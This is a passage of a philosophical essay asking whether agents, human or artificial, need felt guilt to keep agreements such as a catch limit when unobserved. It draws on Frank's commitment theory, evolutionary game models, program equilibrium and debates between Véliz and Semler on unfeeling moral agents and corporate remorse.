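In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Trivers asked how natural selection could favour people who take risks to help non-relatives. He imagined a drowning man who has an even chance of dying if nobody helps him. If a stranger jumps in, there is one chance in twenty that both drown, and otherwise both survive. The rescuer gains nothing from this rescue alone. But if the man later does the same for the rescuer, each will have exchanged a one-in-two risk of dying for two one-in-twenty risks.

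The man can cheat by staying on the bank when his turn comes. Trivers thought that several human emotions evolved to regulate such exchanges. Gratitude moves people to return help, and anger moves them to threaten or drop a partner who doesn't. Guilt is useful to a cheat whose partner has found out, or probably will. If the partner breaks off the relationship, the cheat loses every future exchange, so the cheat benefits from making amends and showing convincingly that they won't cheat again. Trivers also expected selection to favour people who could fake guilt, and then people who could tell when guilt was faked.

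This explains why a crew might apologise once the others have seen its sixty crates, but not why a crew would stop at forty in the fog, when there will be no relationship to repair.

### What a known conscience does to other people's choices

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need trust. He developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one example, Jones wants Smith's $200 briefcase. Smith would have to miss work and lose $300 to take a thief to court. Jones can steal the case safely if he knows that Smith will sue only if it pays. But if he knows that Smith would gladly lose $300 to see a thief punished, he leaves it alone, and Smith never has to go to court.

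Guilt affects the fishing payoffs similarly. Suppose a crew feels guilty if it overfishes when the other crew holds back, but not if both overfish. Let *g* be the catch it would give up to avoid that guilt.

| | Other crew keeps the limit | Other crew overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| This crew keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| This crew overfishes | 5 − *g* | 1 |

If *g* is above 2, the crew does better by keeping the limit when the other crew keeps it too. In terms of money alone, this is a disadvantage, because the crew passes up 2 units whenever it could have cheated.

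Now imagine that the other crew fishes first, in plain view, and cares only about its own catch. If it thinks the second crew is equally selfish, it expects the second crew to overfish whatever happens, so it overfishes too and both earn 1. If it knows that the second crew is prone to guilt, it expects restraint in return for restraint, so it keeps to the limit to earn 3 rather than 1. The second crew's proneness to guilt triples its own earnings by making restraint profitable for the selfish crew, and it feels no guilt because it never cheats.

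The order in which the crews fish matters. If both fish at the same time, a selfish crew overfishes no matter what it knows about its partner's conscience, so a guilt-prone crew has to find a partner that is also prone to guilt. What triggers the guilt also matters. A crew that felt equally bad about every breach would keep to the limit even with a partner that cheats, and would earn nothing.

Anger can protect a crew in the same way. Suppose a cheated crew can cut the cheat's nets, so that the cheat loses 3 and the cheated crew loses 0.5. A calculating crew won't do it, because the fish are already gone. But if the others know that this crew will cut nets in anger, they know that cheating it would leave them with 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from honest fishing. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes guilt and anger as a pair, with guilt restraining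 people when they calculate that cheating would benefit them, and anger moving them to punish when they calculate that punishing wouldn't.

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique by Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel, argues that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and that critics have refuted that idea. The objection is fair if guilt is supposed to stop people from doing what they prefer, all things considered. But in the table, guilt changes what the crew prefers. A crew that would rather have 3 than 5 with a bad conscience is maximising in the ordinary way when it goes home. Frank still has to explain how the others can know about the crew's conscience.

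### Why the guilt has to show

If a selfish crew could look as trustworthy as an honest one without effort, it would, and the others would learn to ignore appearances. Frank therefore relied on signs that people can't easily produce or suppress at will, such as blushing, changes in vocal pitch and movements of certain facial muscles.

Reading these signs takes effort, and Frank used this to explain why cheats never die out. Suppose a crew can find out for certain whether a possible partner is honest, but doing so lowers its earnings by 0.6. An honest crew that checks can always team up with another honest crew and earn 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. An honest crew that takes whatever partner comes along earns, on average, 3 times the share of honest crews in the fleet. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while fewer than 80 per cent of crews are honest. Below that share, honest crews check, cheats have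 to fish with each other and earn 1, and honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks and cheats do better, so the share of honest crews settles at about 80 per cent.

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. They had 99 students talk for thirty minutes in groups of three strangers. The students knew that each would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $3 and the partner nothing. The students could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promise, and the experimenters did not reveal anyone's choices. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, for a total of 198 predictions.

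The students cooperated 74 per cent of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right in 130 cases out of 161, or 81 per cent. Their predictions of defection were right in 21 cases out of 37, or 57 per cent, while random predictions of defection would have been right only 26 per cent of the time. Overall, the students were right in 76 per cent of cases. Always predicting cooperation would have been right in 74 per cent, so the students' skill lay in identifying some of the defectors.

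Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies, one of which found no accuracy. They pooled the results with those of the original test and two earlier replications. Across all six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector. The raw figures from the original 1993 test give a ratio of about 5.5, so that test probably overstated people's accuracy. People still seem to beat chance, even when their partners have good reason to mislead them.

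Honesty may not be worthwhile even when people can tell cooperators from cheats better than chance. Gauthier's condition requires honest boats to be more than twice as likely to recognise one another as to be taken in by a cheat. In the 1993 experiment, players expected cooperation from 89 per cent of the people who went on to cooperate, but also from 60 per cent of those who defected, a ratio of only about one and a half.

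Frank could reply that crews in one harbour watch each other for years rather than half an hour. There is little evidence on whether acquaintance improves prediction. In one of the earlier replications, the few players who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances did no better than chance.

It is also unclear whether the players were reading emotions. They might instead have noticed who made promises readily and who changed the subject. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank's account but leaves open which emotions have distinctive outward signs and whether people can recognise them better than by guessing.

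### What evolutionary models call guilt

In evolutionary models, strategies compete in a simulated population, and those that earn more become more common. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains in Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that she models the behaviours associated with guilt rather than the emotion itself. If these behaviours bring an advantage, selection should to some extent favour whatever causes them.

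Sarita Rosenstock and O'Connor used this method to study apology. Their players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes defect by mistake. A guilt-prone player then apologises and goes back to cooperating. Guilt-prone players compete with unconditional cooperators, defectors, players who never forgive, and fakers who apologise and defect again. Guilt either makes an apology more believable or lowers the payoff of the player who apologises. Guilt-prone players did best when relationships were long, when apologising reduced their payoff by a small or moderate amount, and when guilt was hard to fake.

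The fishing payoffs show why it can help if a crew has to give something up to apologise. With a nine-in-ten chance of another night each time, restored cooperation is again worth 18 units, so a crew that has overfished by mistake should be willing to give up anything less than that to make its apology count. A faker who cheats and apologises every night earns 5 units minus whatever the apology takes. If it takes more than 2, the faker earns less than an honest crew. An apology that takes 4 units of pride or compensation is a small loss for a crew that seldom needs it, but it leaves the faker with 1 unit a night, compared with 3 for an honest crew.

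In 2017 Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled guilt as a counter that goes up with each defection. When it reaches a threshold, a guilt-prone agent reduces its own payoff to relieve the guilt. Agents that did this whoever they were playing died out, because agents without guilt exploited them without penalising themselves. Cooperation flourished when agents punished themselves only when playing others that did the same. In later simulations by Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, unconditionally guilt-prone agents fared better when agents interacted mainly with their neighbours, because they could form clusters that protected them from exploiters.

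The "guilt" in these models is a number subtracted from a payoff, or a probability that a partner believes an apology. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) describe their evolutionary work as "sans emotions", although it includes guilt. So the models support the claim that something with guilt's effects can be worth having, but they give no reason to think it must be felt.

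A simulated emotion can also work against cooperation. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) simulates a population, initially of 100 agents, that shares a resource that regrows. Each agent has a mood, which reflects how well things have gone for it recently, and evolution determines how the mood affects its appetite. When the agents only competed, they evolved to consume more in a bad mood, until the resource ran out and the population collapsed. When they could punish anyone who took more than they tolerated, they evolved to consume less in a bad mood, which had come to work as a sign of others' disapproval. Both populations had moods, so the difference came from punishment.

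### Needing one another and thinking as "we"

Frank asks what could stop people who are tempted to cheat. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello starts instead from people's need for each other. Great apes already invest in the relatives and friends they depend on, for instance by grooming them or taking their side in fights. Tomasello thinks that early humans came to depend on partners for most of their food some 400,000 years ago. Anyone whose partner starved or left would soon go hungry too, so selection favoured sympathy for partners.

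The next step involves thinking as well as feeling. Two hunters with a joint goal each have a role, and both understand what each role requires, so the same standard applies to whoever fills it. They also see that both are needed, which supports an equal claim to the meat, and that a bystander who did nothing has no such claim. They then commit themselves to the hunt, much as Gilbert describes. If one lets the other down, the partner protests on behalf of what "we" agreed, and the offender, being part of that "we", accepts the protest. In Tomasello's account, guilt is largely this judgement applied to oneself. Much later, cultural groups extended it from pairs of hunters to everyone who shares "our" way of doing things.

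Guilt as Tomasello describes it is harder to replace with a payoff term than guilt as Frank describes it. A crew that stops at forty only to avoid a payoff loss of *g* would take a pill that removed the guilt and then keep fishing. A crew that judges its conduct by what "we" agreed would have no reason to take the pill, because fishing on would still let the others down. But this makes the feeling less important, since the judgement now restrains the crew, as the unpleasantness of guilt does in Frank's account. Our ancestors may well have come to make such judgements through sympathy. That would support the historical reading of "requires", but it would leave open whether agents with a different history could make them without sympathy.

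### Loyalty and the better offer

A loyal partner stays when a better offer arrives, and Frank thought this explained much about love. People choose a spouse before they have met everyone they might prefer, so each has reason to worry about whom the other will meet next. Someone who stays only while their spouse compares well with the alternatives offers little security, but someone in love isn't making that comparison.

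*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this refusal to compare as a game. Suppose an engineer earns 3 for each night spent keeping a boat's engine running. Every evening a sealed envelope arrives with an offer of other work for that night, worth 5 nine times in ten and 25 one time in ten. The skipper gains 2 if the engineer stays and loses 30 if the engineer goes. After each night, if the skipper wants the arrangement to continue, there is a three-in-four chance that it does.

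An engineer who always stays can expect 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 units in total. An engineer who opens an envelope and finds an offer of 25 therefore does better to go, even though the skipper will then end the arrangement. An engineer who stays only when the offer is small leaves the skipper worse off than having no engineer, with an average loss of 1.2 a night. So the skipper should end the arrangement as soon as the engineer opens an envelope. The engineer then has to decide without looking, and the average offer is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7, which is less than 12. Under that threat, the engineer does best to leave the envelopes shut and stay every night, including the nights when the offer is 25.

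This depends on whether the skipper can tell that the engineer has looked. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often can, since hesitation shows. We are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and wary of one who first asks how long it is. Friends take offence if we repay a favour immediately, perhaps because it suggests that we have been keeping count.

A gut feeling or an attachment usually stops people from opening the envelope. But the engineer could be indifferent to the skipper and follow a policy of not opening envelopes until the season ends. The skipper would get the same nights' work from an indifferent engineer as from an attached one, but the two would differ in situations the policy doesn't cover. If the skipper falls ill and the boat stays in port, the policy doesn't require the engineer to do anything, while an attached engineer may bring the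 skipper some soup. An attached engineer will probably also want to come back next season, after the policy has ended.

Attachment is also harder to abandon than a policy, because people can often drop a policy by choice but can't decide to stop being fond of a friend. Fondness is therefore a better guarantee in humans, though not necessarily in machines. An autopilot whose owner cannot alter its software during the season will keep to its policy without any fondness. A policy can also include sensible exceptions from the start, such as leaving if the skipper takes up smuggling, whereas attachment often survives the discovery that a friend has done something terrible.

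### Other ways to be reliable

If emotions are useful because they make people predictable under temptation, other devices that do the same might replace them. The simplest is a deposit that each crew leaves with the harbourmaster, who gives it to the other crews if the depositor breaks the limit. Pereira and colleagues found in simulations that prior agreements with penalties supported cooperation better than punishment alone, despite the cost of arranging them. Raising the penalty had no further effect once it roughly equalled that cost plus the benefit of cooperating.

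That result assumes that victims can identify a breach and collect the deposit. If the chance of catching a cheat is *x*, a deposit deters a gain of 2 only if it is larger than 2/*x*. The deposit must therefore exceed 4 units if the chance is one in two, and 40 if it is one in twenty. An honest crew could lose that much because of a faulty set of scales. In the fog, cheats can't be caught, so no deposit is large enough. Guilt has an advantage here because the crew always knows what it has caught. Others still need to know in advance whether the crew is prone to guilt, but they don't need to monitor what it does.

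Reputation also fails in the fog, and it does little to restrain a skipper who is about to retire or move to a port where nobody has heard the gossip. Enforcing a contract requires a court and proof of the breach. Contracts also leave gaps, since the crews may not have thought to specify whether fish thrown back dead count towards the forty. People still have to report breaches and refuse bribes, so a contract partly replaces the crews' need to trust each other with a need to trust officials.

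Programs that can read each other's code avoid most of these difficulties. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who don't choose an action directly. Each submits a program, and each program receives the text of both programs before it chooses. Two boats could both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the limit; otherwise, overfish.*

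When both boats submit it, the texts match, both keep the limit and each earns 3. If one owner submits anything else, such as a program that always overfishes, the texts don't match, so the other boat overfishes and the owner who switched earns at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching. The arrangement works even in fog, and even if the boats never meet again and nobody detects breaches afterwards, because the submitted programs determine what each boat does.

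The one-line program is brittle. If one owner adds a blank space, both boats overfish, although both programs would do the same thing. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more tolerant program. It usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but with a small probability it keeps the limit without simulating anything. Without that exception, two such programs would simulate each other for ever. If the probability is one in a hundred, a boat that always overfishes earns only 1.04 on average against this program, while two copies of the program earn 3 each.

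Owners must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. A cheat could publish the honest program and install another, much as a person could fake a blush. Human brains have no published code. The method also doesn't guarantee fair terms. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. For example, one boat could overfish with a probability of three in five while the other always holds back. The first would earn 4.2 on average and the second 1.2, but the second would have no reason to switch because it would get only 1 if it did.

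So there is at least one way for an agent to be reliable without guilt when no one is watching. It works for agents that can let others inspect their decision rules. Most people can reveal theirs only indirectly, through their faces, habits and friendships, so much of Frank's argument that emotions make up for this still applies to them.

### When the emotions misfire

Emotions are unreliable in their own ways. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts that Frank opened his book with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, in which some Hatfields massacred some McCoys and provoked revenge. Anger deters only while nobody tests it. If one crew cuts the nets of another that can't let an injury pass, the second crew will cut the first's nets in return. If both crews are like this, each loses 3.5 units per round, 3 in damaged nets and 0.5 spent on cutting the other's. Each can also sincerely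 believe that the other started it. A known temper can even be a means of extortion, if the other crews give a bad-tempered skipper an extra twenty crates to keep the peace.

Loyalty goes wrong by favouring particular people. The deckhand who keeps quiet about the skipper's sixty crates may sincerely feel guilty about deceiving the fleet, but would feel guiltier about betraying the skipper. The other crews therefore can't rely on the deckhand as a witness, even though the skipper can count on the same deckhand to stand by the boat in any weather.

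## Whether a feeling or only its role is needed

Suppose a boat with nothing like guilt would take sixty crates in the fog. Its builder could give it functional guilt, a state that plays the same role as guilt. This would be enough unless the feeling of guilt contributes something that its role does not.

### Agents that act well and feel nothing

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, insult people and apologise afterwards, all without pleasure, pain, sympathy or remorse. Véliz accepts that we can imagine this creature and that it could do a lot of good and harm. But doing harm does not make something a moral agent, since a hurricane can do it too, and Véliz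 denies that we can coherently imagine the zombie as one.

On this view, the zombie lacks sentience, which Véliz defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Moral agents must govern themselves and respond to reasons, and Véliz doubts that a zombie can do either. To govern itself, it would need motives of its own. If it never feels desire, fear or hope, it may pursue goals, but it can't endorse them. As for reasons, suppose the zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts and asks it to stop. Véliz thinks it unclear that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain.

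Véliz calls sentience in people an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine the results, flinch at the thought of injuring someone or enjoy the thought of pleasing them, and these reactions move us. Véliz follows Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. On this view, the "values" of an unfeeling machine would be items on a list, each perhaps with a number for its weight. Railton's agents fit that description, because their concern for others was a weight in a value function, so if Véliz is right, they don't value anyone's welfare.

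One reply is that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Véliz answers that no set of rules captures morality, so a machine will follow proxies that sometimes fail. A program that avoids making people cry will do the wrong thing when a child needs a vaccination, and a programmer who adds an exception for vaccinations will have missed others. Véliz also worries that if we treat machines as responsible, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame.

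These are sensible worries about machines that people actually build, but they don't apply to the zombie, which by definition handles the vaccination just as a good doctor would. The risk that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their software is a reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but it doesn't determine what is one. The case against the zombie therefore has to rest on the example of the trodden foot and on Hume's claim about motivation.

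### The blind person's concept of red

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) discusses a related argument by Raffaele Rodogno (2016). Rodogno held that we can use the concept *morally wrong* correctly only if we know when to attribute certain emotions. He compared this with the concept *red*. A blind person with a device that told her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touched could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she couldn't grasp why one colour calms people and another doesn't, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, an agent that has never felt a moral emotion would miss part of what "wrong" means.

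Semler replies that this sets too high a standard for having a concept. It is implausible that the blind person lacks the concept of red altogether just because she can't make some inferences. Philosophers usually assume that Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room, already has the concept of red. They argue about whether she learns something new when she first sees it. The blind person can also find out that blue calms people and study the neural mechanism. She might even work out for herself that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red.

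Rodogno's own wording partly supports Semler, since knowing when an emotion is appropriate is different from having it. Someone who has never been jealous can still see that a friend's jealousy is absurd. If wrongness depends on when guilt would make sense, as Gibbard thought, an agent might be able to judge what is wrong without ever feeling guilty.

But the comparison raises a harder problem, because the blind person relies on sighted people, who decided which frequencies count as red and reported that blue calms them. An unfeeling boat could learn from human crews in the same way. Say a boat keeps to forty crates but follows another crew out every night and fishes the shoal that crew has found. The agreement doesn't mention this. Human crews would notice their irritation and argue about whether it was justified, and the boat could learn to predict what they would conclude.

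In a fleet where nobody had ever felt anything, there would be no irritation to predict. The boats would need another method, such as asking whether they could all accept a rule that allows following, and that might work perfectly well. But they would then use "wrong" to mean something like "against terms we could all accept", while a sentimentalist uses it to mean "deserving guilt or resentment". Sentimentalists would call this a different concept, but people who think morality was always about acceptable terms would see no change.

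### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers joining a team that wants to build a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The engineers can give their robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It can have access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. Semler argues that the robot could have each of the four capacities that a moral agent needs.

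A moral agent must be able to act. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone might take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Intending is mostly planning. The nature of desire is more contested, but Semler adopts the common view that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it.

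Some philosophers instead identify desire with enjoying or anticipating its satisfaction. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is separate from its effect. The objection works against pleasure that follows satisfaction but is weaker against pleasure in anticipation, which comes early enough to be part of the desire.

The robot also needs moral concepts. People can have the concept of sandpaper without touching any, if they know it is rough, and they can know what a promise is without ever having had one broken to them. Pain is more difficult because we know our own pain by feeling it. But we also have a third-person concept of pain that we apply to other people, and the robot would have only that one. It would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people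 do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice what matters, count it for or against an action and adjust what it does. For example, Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer path and injure nobody. A robot in his place could recognise the likely injury from a description or physical signs and take the longer path without feeling a pang. Véliz holds that an agent responds to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler points out that people often decide well when they feel no pull, or when fear or self-interest pulls them towards the wrong choice.

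Finally, Semler considers moral understanding, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Véliz grants that we can sympathise with a woman in childbirth without having given birth, but thinks we need to have felt some pain to do so. Semler asks what having felt pain contributes. Mel has been sad, but a depressed person could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. We also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

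These cases show that people can reason far beyond their own experience. Semler admits they don't show that anyone could do so with no experience at all, because everyone in them has felt something. We may understand what is bad about an octopus's pain only because we have been in pain ourselves. An agent that had never felt anything might have to take "pain is bad" on trust. Semler calls the claim about understanding partly speculative and asks the other side to explain why such knowledge would be insufficient.

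The catch limit is an easier case than the octopus. Understanding why sixty crates is a breach requires knowing what the crews agreed and that the others kept their side, but it doesn't require knowing what hunger feels like. Experience matters more, if it matters at all, for understanding cruelty than for understanding a broken agreement.

### What would move an unfeeling agent

One objection is that the robot might understand all this and still not act on it. This is the most important objection for the catch limit, because the crew in the fog knows what it agreed to. Semler accepts that people often help because it feels good, or intervene because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and even allows that human moral agency may require emotion. But most philosophers reject psychological egoism, which in its hedonist version holds that people always act for their own pleasure. Semler concludes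 that if people sometimes act for others' sake, however it makes them feel, moral motivation could exist without feelings.

The failure of egoism isn't enough to establish that conclusion. A father who jumps into a river after his daughter isn't trying to make himself feel better, so egoism is false of him, but his terror for her may still make him jump. Véliz can accept that people can aim at something other than their own feelings and still say that without feelings they wouldn't aim at anything. Semler also appeals to Kantians, who think the moral law should guide us independently of our desires. But Kant himself thought that a human being without moral feeling could not become aware of any duty.

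Semler's better reply is that an unfeeling agent can want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, because it gets no pleasure from satisfying those. It would act for others' benefit, though not from imagining how they feel.

Véliz would call these instructions, not desires. In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it, but the struggle isn't a reason for the robot because it is only following its program. People didn't choose their concern for others, which came from evolution and their upbringing, so an outside origin can't be enough to make something an instruction rather than a desire. A more plausible difference is flexibility. A robot that merely follows an instruction will keep offering to carry weights for someone who is training with them, while one that wants people to be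 better off will stop once it sees what they are doing. This difference is in how the robots work and doesn't depend on either of them feeling anything.

A feeling doesn't guarantee good conduct in the fog either. Conduct depends on how much the state, felt or unfelt, influences the decision. A crew with a faint pang of guilt and a large debt will probably take the sixty crates, but a boat will go home if its commitment outweighs the extra catch. In humans, guilt may get its influence from being unpleasant, but a designer could give an unfelt state as much influence as the task requires.

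Véliz could still insist that the boat that went home didn't act for a moral reason. If that's right, the boat isn't the full moral agent that Semler wants to build, but it might meet the weaker requirements for taking part in a norm-governed practice.

### What the zombie can prove

Semler uses the zombie to support the claims about concepts and understanding. The zombie uses the word "wrong" as we do. If it harms someone, it can explain why that was wrong and offer compensation, though it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. Semler sees no reason why this one gap should stop us from holding it responsible, but accepts that people who, like Strawson, explain responsibility through emotions will not be convinced.

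The zombie is an objection to the view that feelings are needed because of what they enable people to do. If flinching at the thought of a knife makes people careful, the zombie has an unfelt state that makes it equally careful. It is also as quick as we are to notice a slight, apply a rule to a new case or resist temptation. Anyone who still holds that feelings are needed must therefore claim that they matter for some reason other than the abilities they give us.

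The zombie example can't refute Véliz's claim that nothing can know it did wrong unless it has felt something. Semler describes the zombie as *knowing* that it did wrong, which assumes that this knowledge doesn't require feeling. On Véliz's view, the zombie only says what someone with that knowledge would say. Its talking exactly as we do can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that as part of the example. Véliz's formula, "entities that do not feel cannot value", assumes the opposite of Semler's view just as plainly.

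The example also assumes that something could work exactly as a human being does and feel nothing. Some philosophers think that consciousness is nothing more than the right functional organisation. If they are right, zombies are impossible, and a machine with a state that does everything guilt does in a human mind would feel guilty. Even then, cooperation might not require feeling, because keeping a catch limit may take only a small part of what guilt does, and an autopilot with only that part would be far from a duplicate of a person.

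Semler's argument concerns what is possible in principle. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argued that the AI systems of the time, including language models, lacked even the mental states that intentional action requires.

### A company that has done wrong

Unlike zombies, companies exist, and few people think a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that if companies can have beliefs and desires of their own, they can also have the equivalents of guilt and indignation. Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals that is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment.

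Acme has begun to make steel additives at a large profit. A competitor, B-Corp, publishes detailed claims that the new production line has polluted the river beside the plant, prompting a public outcry. Acme investigates and finds that the line uses the polluting chemicals, lacks safety measures that would have contained them and seems to be consuming too much solvent. The board votes unanimously to accept that Acme is responsible. This acknowledgement corresponds to a guilty person's belief that they are to blame.

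Acme then starts to repair the harm. It reprimands the managers who designed the line, gives money to causes connected with the river, and begins the long, expensive job of assessing the damage in order to clean it up. It also hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. Other changes are unplanned. Employees become more careful, their colleagues tolerate or encourage this, and the extra care eventually becomes normal at Acme.

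Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme's response need not be mere public relations, since the company can pay compensation because its settled position is that one pays for the harm one causes. Acme may have adopted that position partly to protect its image, but people's readiness to make amends may also have strategic origins. The pollution case is not a strong test of this, since Acme acts only after the outcry. A better test would be a leak that only Acme's own instruments had recorded. If the company's procedures brought the reading to the board, and the board paid for a clean-up that nobody outside knew was necessary, Acme would have done what the other crews hope a boat in the fog will do.

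In the story, a fuller investigation clears Acme and finds that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to protect itself. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers retaliation. The proposals grow harsher while B-Corp denies responsibility. Björnsson and Hess count this as the equivalent of indignation. The withdrawn apologies also show that Acme's guilt, unlike some human guilt, depended on evidence.

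Björnsson and Hess call Acme's states "moral equivalents" of guilt and indignation, meaning that they have whatever features of those emotions a moral agent needs. They don't insist that Acme literally has the emotions, and they deny that the feel is one of the features needed. Some critics think that guilt has to hurt, because an indignant person wants the wrongdoer to suffer. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company that is changing its values comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments. This conflict is disruptive, and the company has a motive to avoid it, just as people have a motive to avoid pain. The reply may satisfy someone who wants the wrong to set the company back, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who wants the company to feel bad about it.

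Hess defends a similar view in Kantian terms in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018). A company can, without being conscious, act on principles that everyone could follow, treat people as ends in themselves and adopt those principles for itself. Kant's view of moral feeling is a difficulty for this position. But if a company can detect that a profitable plan conflicts with its principles, and drops the plan for that reason, it seems to have something that does what moral feeling does in us.

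### Borrowed feelings

Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme could have its equivalent of guilt about the river even if nobody who works there felt guilty, so the company's guilt need not be the guilt of its staff. Board members might vote to accept responsibility because Acme's evidence and policies point that way, while privately thinking that doing so is a mistake. Employees who feel no guilt can carry out the clean-up. LeBar (2019) emphasises that, on this account, the company itself must have the relevant properties, and it isn't enough for its members to have them.

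Even so, Acme may depend on people who are capable of guilt. Björnsson and Hess suggest that Acme could keep moral considerations in view by hiring people with a good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt. Those people presumably acquired some of that understanding by feeling guilty. As Semler notes, companies contain conscious members, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that the members' consciousness still helps give rise to the group's agency.

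Acme is therefore like an autopilot in a fleet with three human crews, and its example can't show that a practice could work without any feelings. If we imagined software replacing Acme's employees one at a time until no people were left, we would be back to the case of Semler's robot.

### The demand for remorse

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, people in New Orleans were furious with BP. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but the company had sold these years earlier, so the boycott hurt only the independent owners. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) thinks this frustration reflects something important about companies. He grants that they may have an equivalent of guilt but denies that they can have an equivalent of remorse.

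Shoemaker infers the aim of angry blame from what makes people give it up. In psychological research, the best predictor of forgiveness is sincere remorse. Apologies and compensation matter largely as signs of remorse, and we are likely to withdraw our forgiveness if we discover it was faked. Shoemaker describes remorse as a painful recognition of what you did to someone, seen from their point of view. Its value to the victim doesn't depend on what it leads the wrongdoer to do or learn, so better procedures can't replace it.

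This is the strongest objection to functional guilt because it concerns something victims want from the feeling itself. But the example of the faker doesn't quite prove it, because a person who fakes remorse usually lacks concern for the victim as well as pain, and we may mind the lack of concern more. To separate the two, we would have to consider someone who understood what they had done to us and spent years putting it right because it mattered to us, but never felt any pain about it. Some victims would forgive such a person, while others would feel that something was still missing.

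Shoemaker's argument also covers only angry blame. He allows that people can blame without emotion, for example by publicly criticising someone for a rude comment online and then unfriending them, whether or not they respond. His solution is to distinguish kinds of responsibility, so that a company can have one kind without another. If a boat that felt nothing were cheated, it would lose fish but have no hurt feelings for the cheat to share. It could demand its share of the catch and a change of conduct without wanting remorse. A lack of remorse is a problem for people who deal with unfeeling agents, but much less of a problem for unfeeling agents that deal only with each other.

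### Who wins if functional guilt is enough?

If functional guilt is enough, sentimentalists can claim to be right because the boat wouldn't keep the agreement until its builder gave it guilt, and their opponents can claim the same because the boat feels nothing.

Only some sentimentalists could make this claim. Gibbard could, because he identified guilt by what triggers it and what it moves people to do. The claim is inconsistent with Véliz's view that a state nobody feels can't make anything matter. Railton's argument works either way, because he claimed only that cooperation doesn't depend on feelings.

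The dispute is partly over the word "guilt", but it also concerns how much of guilt's role an agent needs. If the agent needs only a penalty that makes cheating less attractive, the sentimentalists' opponents have the better case, since any agent with goals can have one. But it may need a state that starts when it breaks a norm, whether or not anyone notices, and that competes with its other goals for attention until it has made amends to those it wronged. In that case, sentimentalists have discovered something about norms, because an engineer who thought only about foresight and self-control might have left that state out.

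A simple procedure might be enough for the catch limit, because everyone can count what a boat owes. When a boat finds that its scales were faulty, it could report the excess, tell the other crews and land fewer crates the next night. A procedure is less help when a boat follows another crew to its shoal, because nobody wrote one for that. To put things right without waiting for a complaint, the boat would have to keep checking whether it might be wronging the others, and be ready to change its behaviour if it was. That is much closer to having a conscience, whether or not the boat feels anything.

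## What psychopathy, autism and brain injury show

Psychologists can't study zombies, but they have tested whether people who feel much less guilt or sympathy than others still know and keep rules. The results bear mainly on the motivational claim, that human crews would cheat in the fog if they felt no guilt. Philosophers on both sides have cited these results with more confidence than the studies justify. The samples are often small, and no condition removes one emotion and leaves the rest of the mind unchanged.

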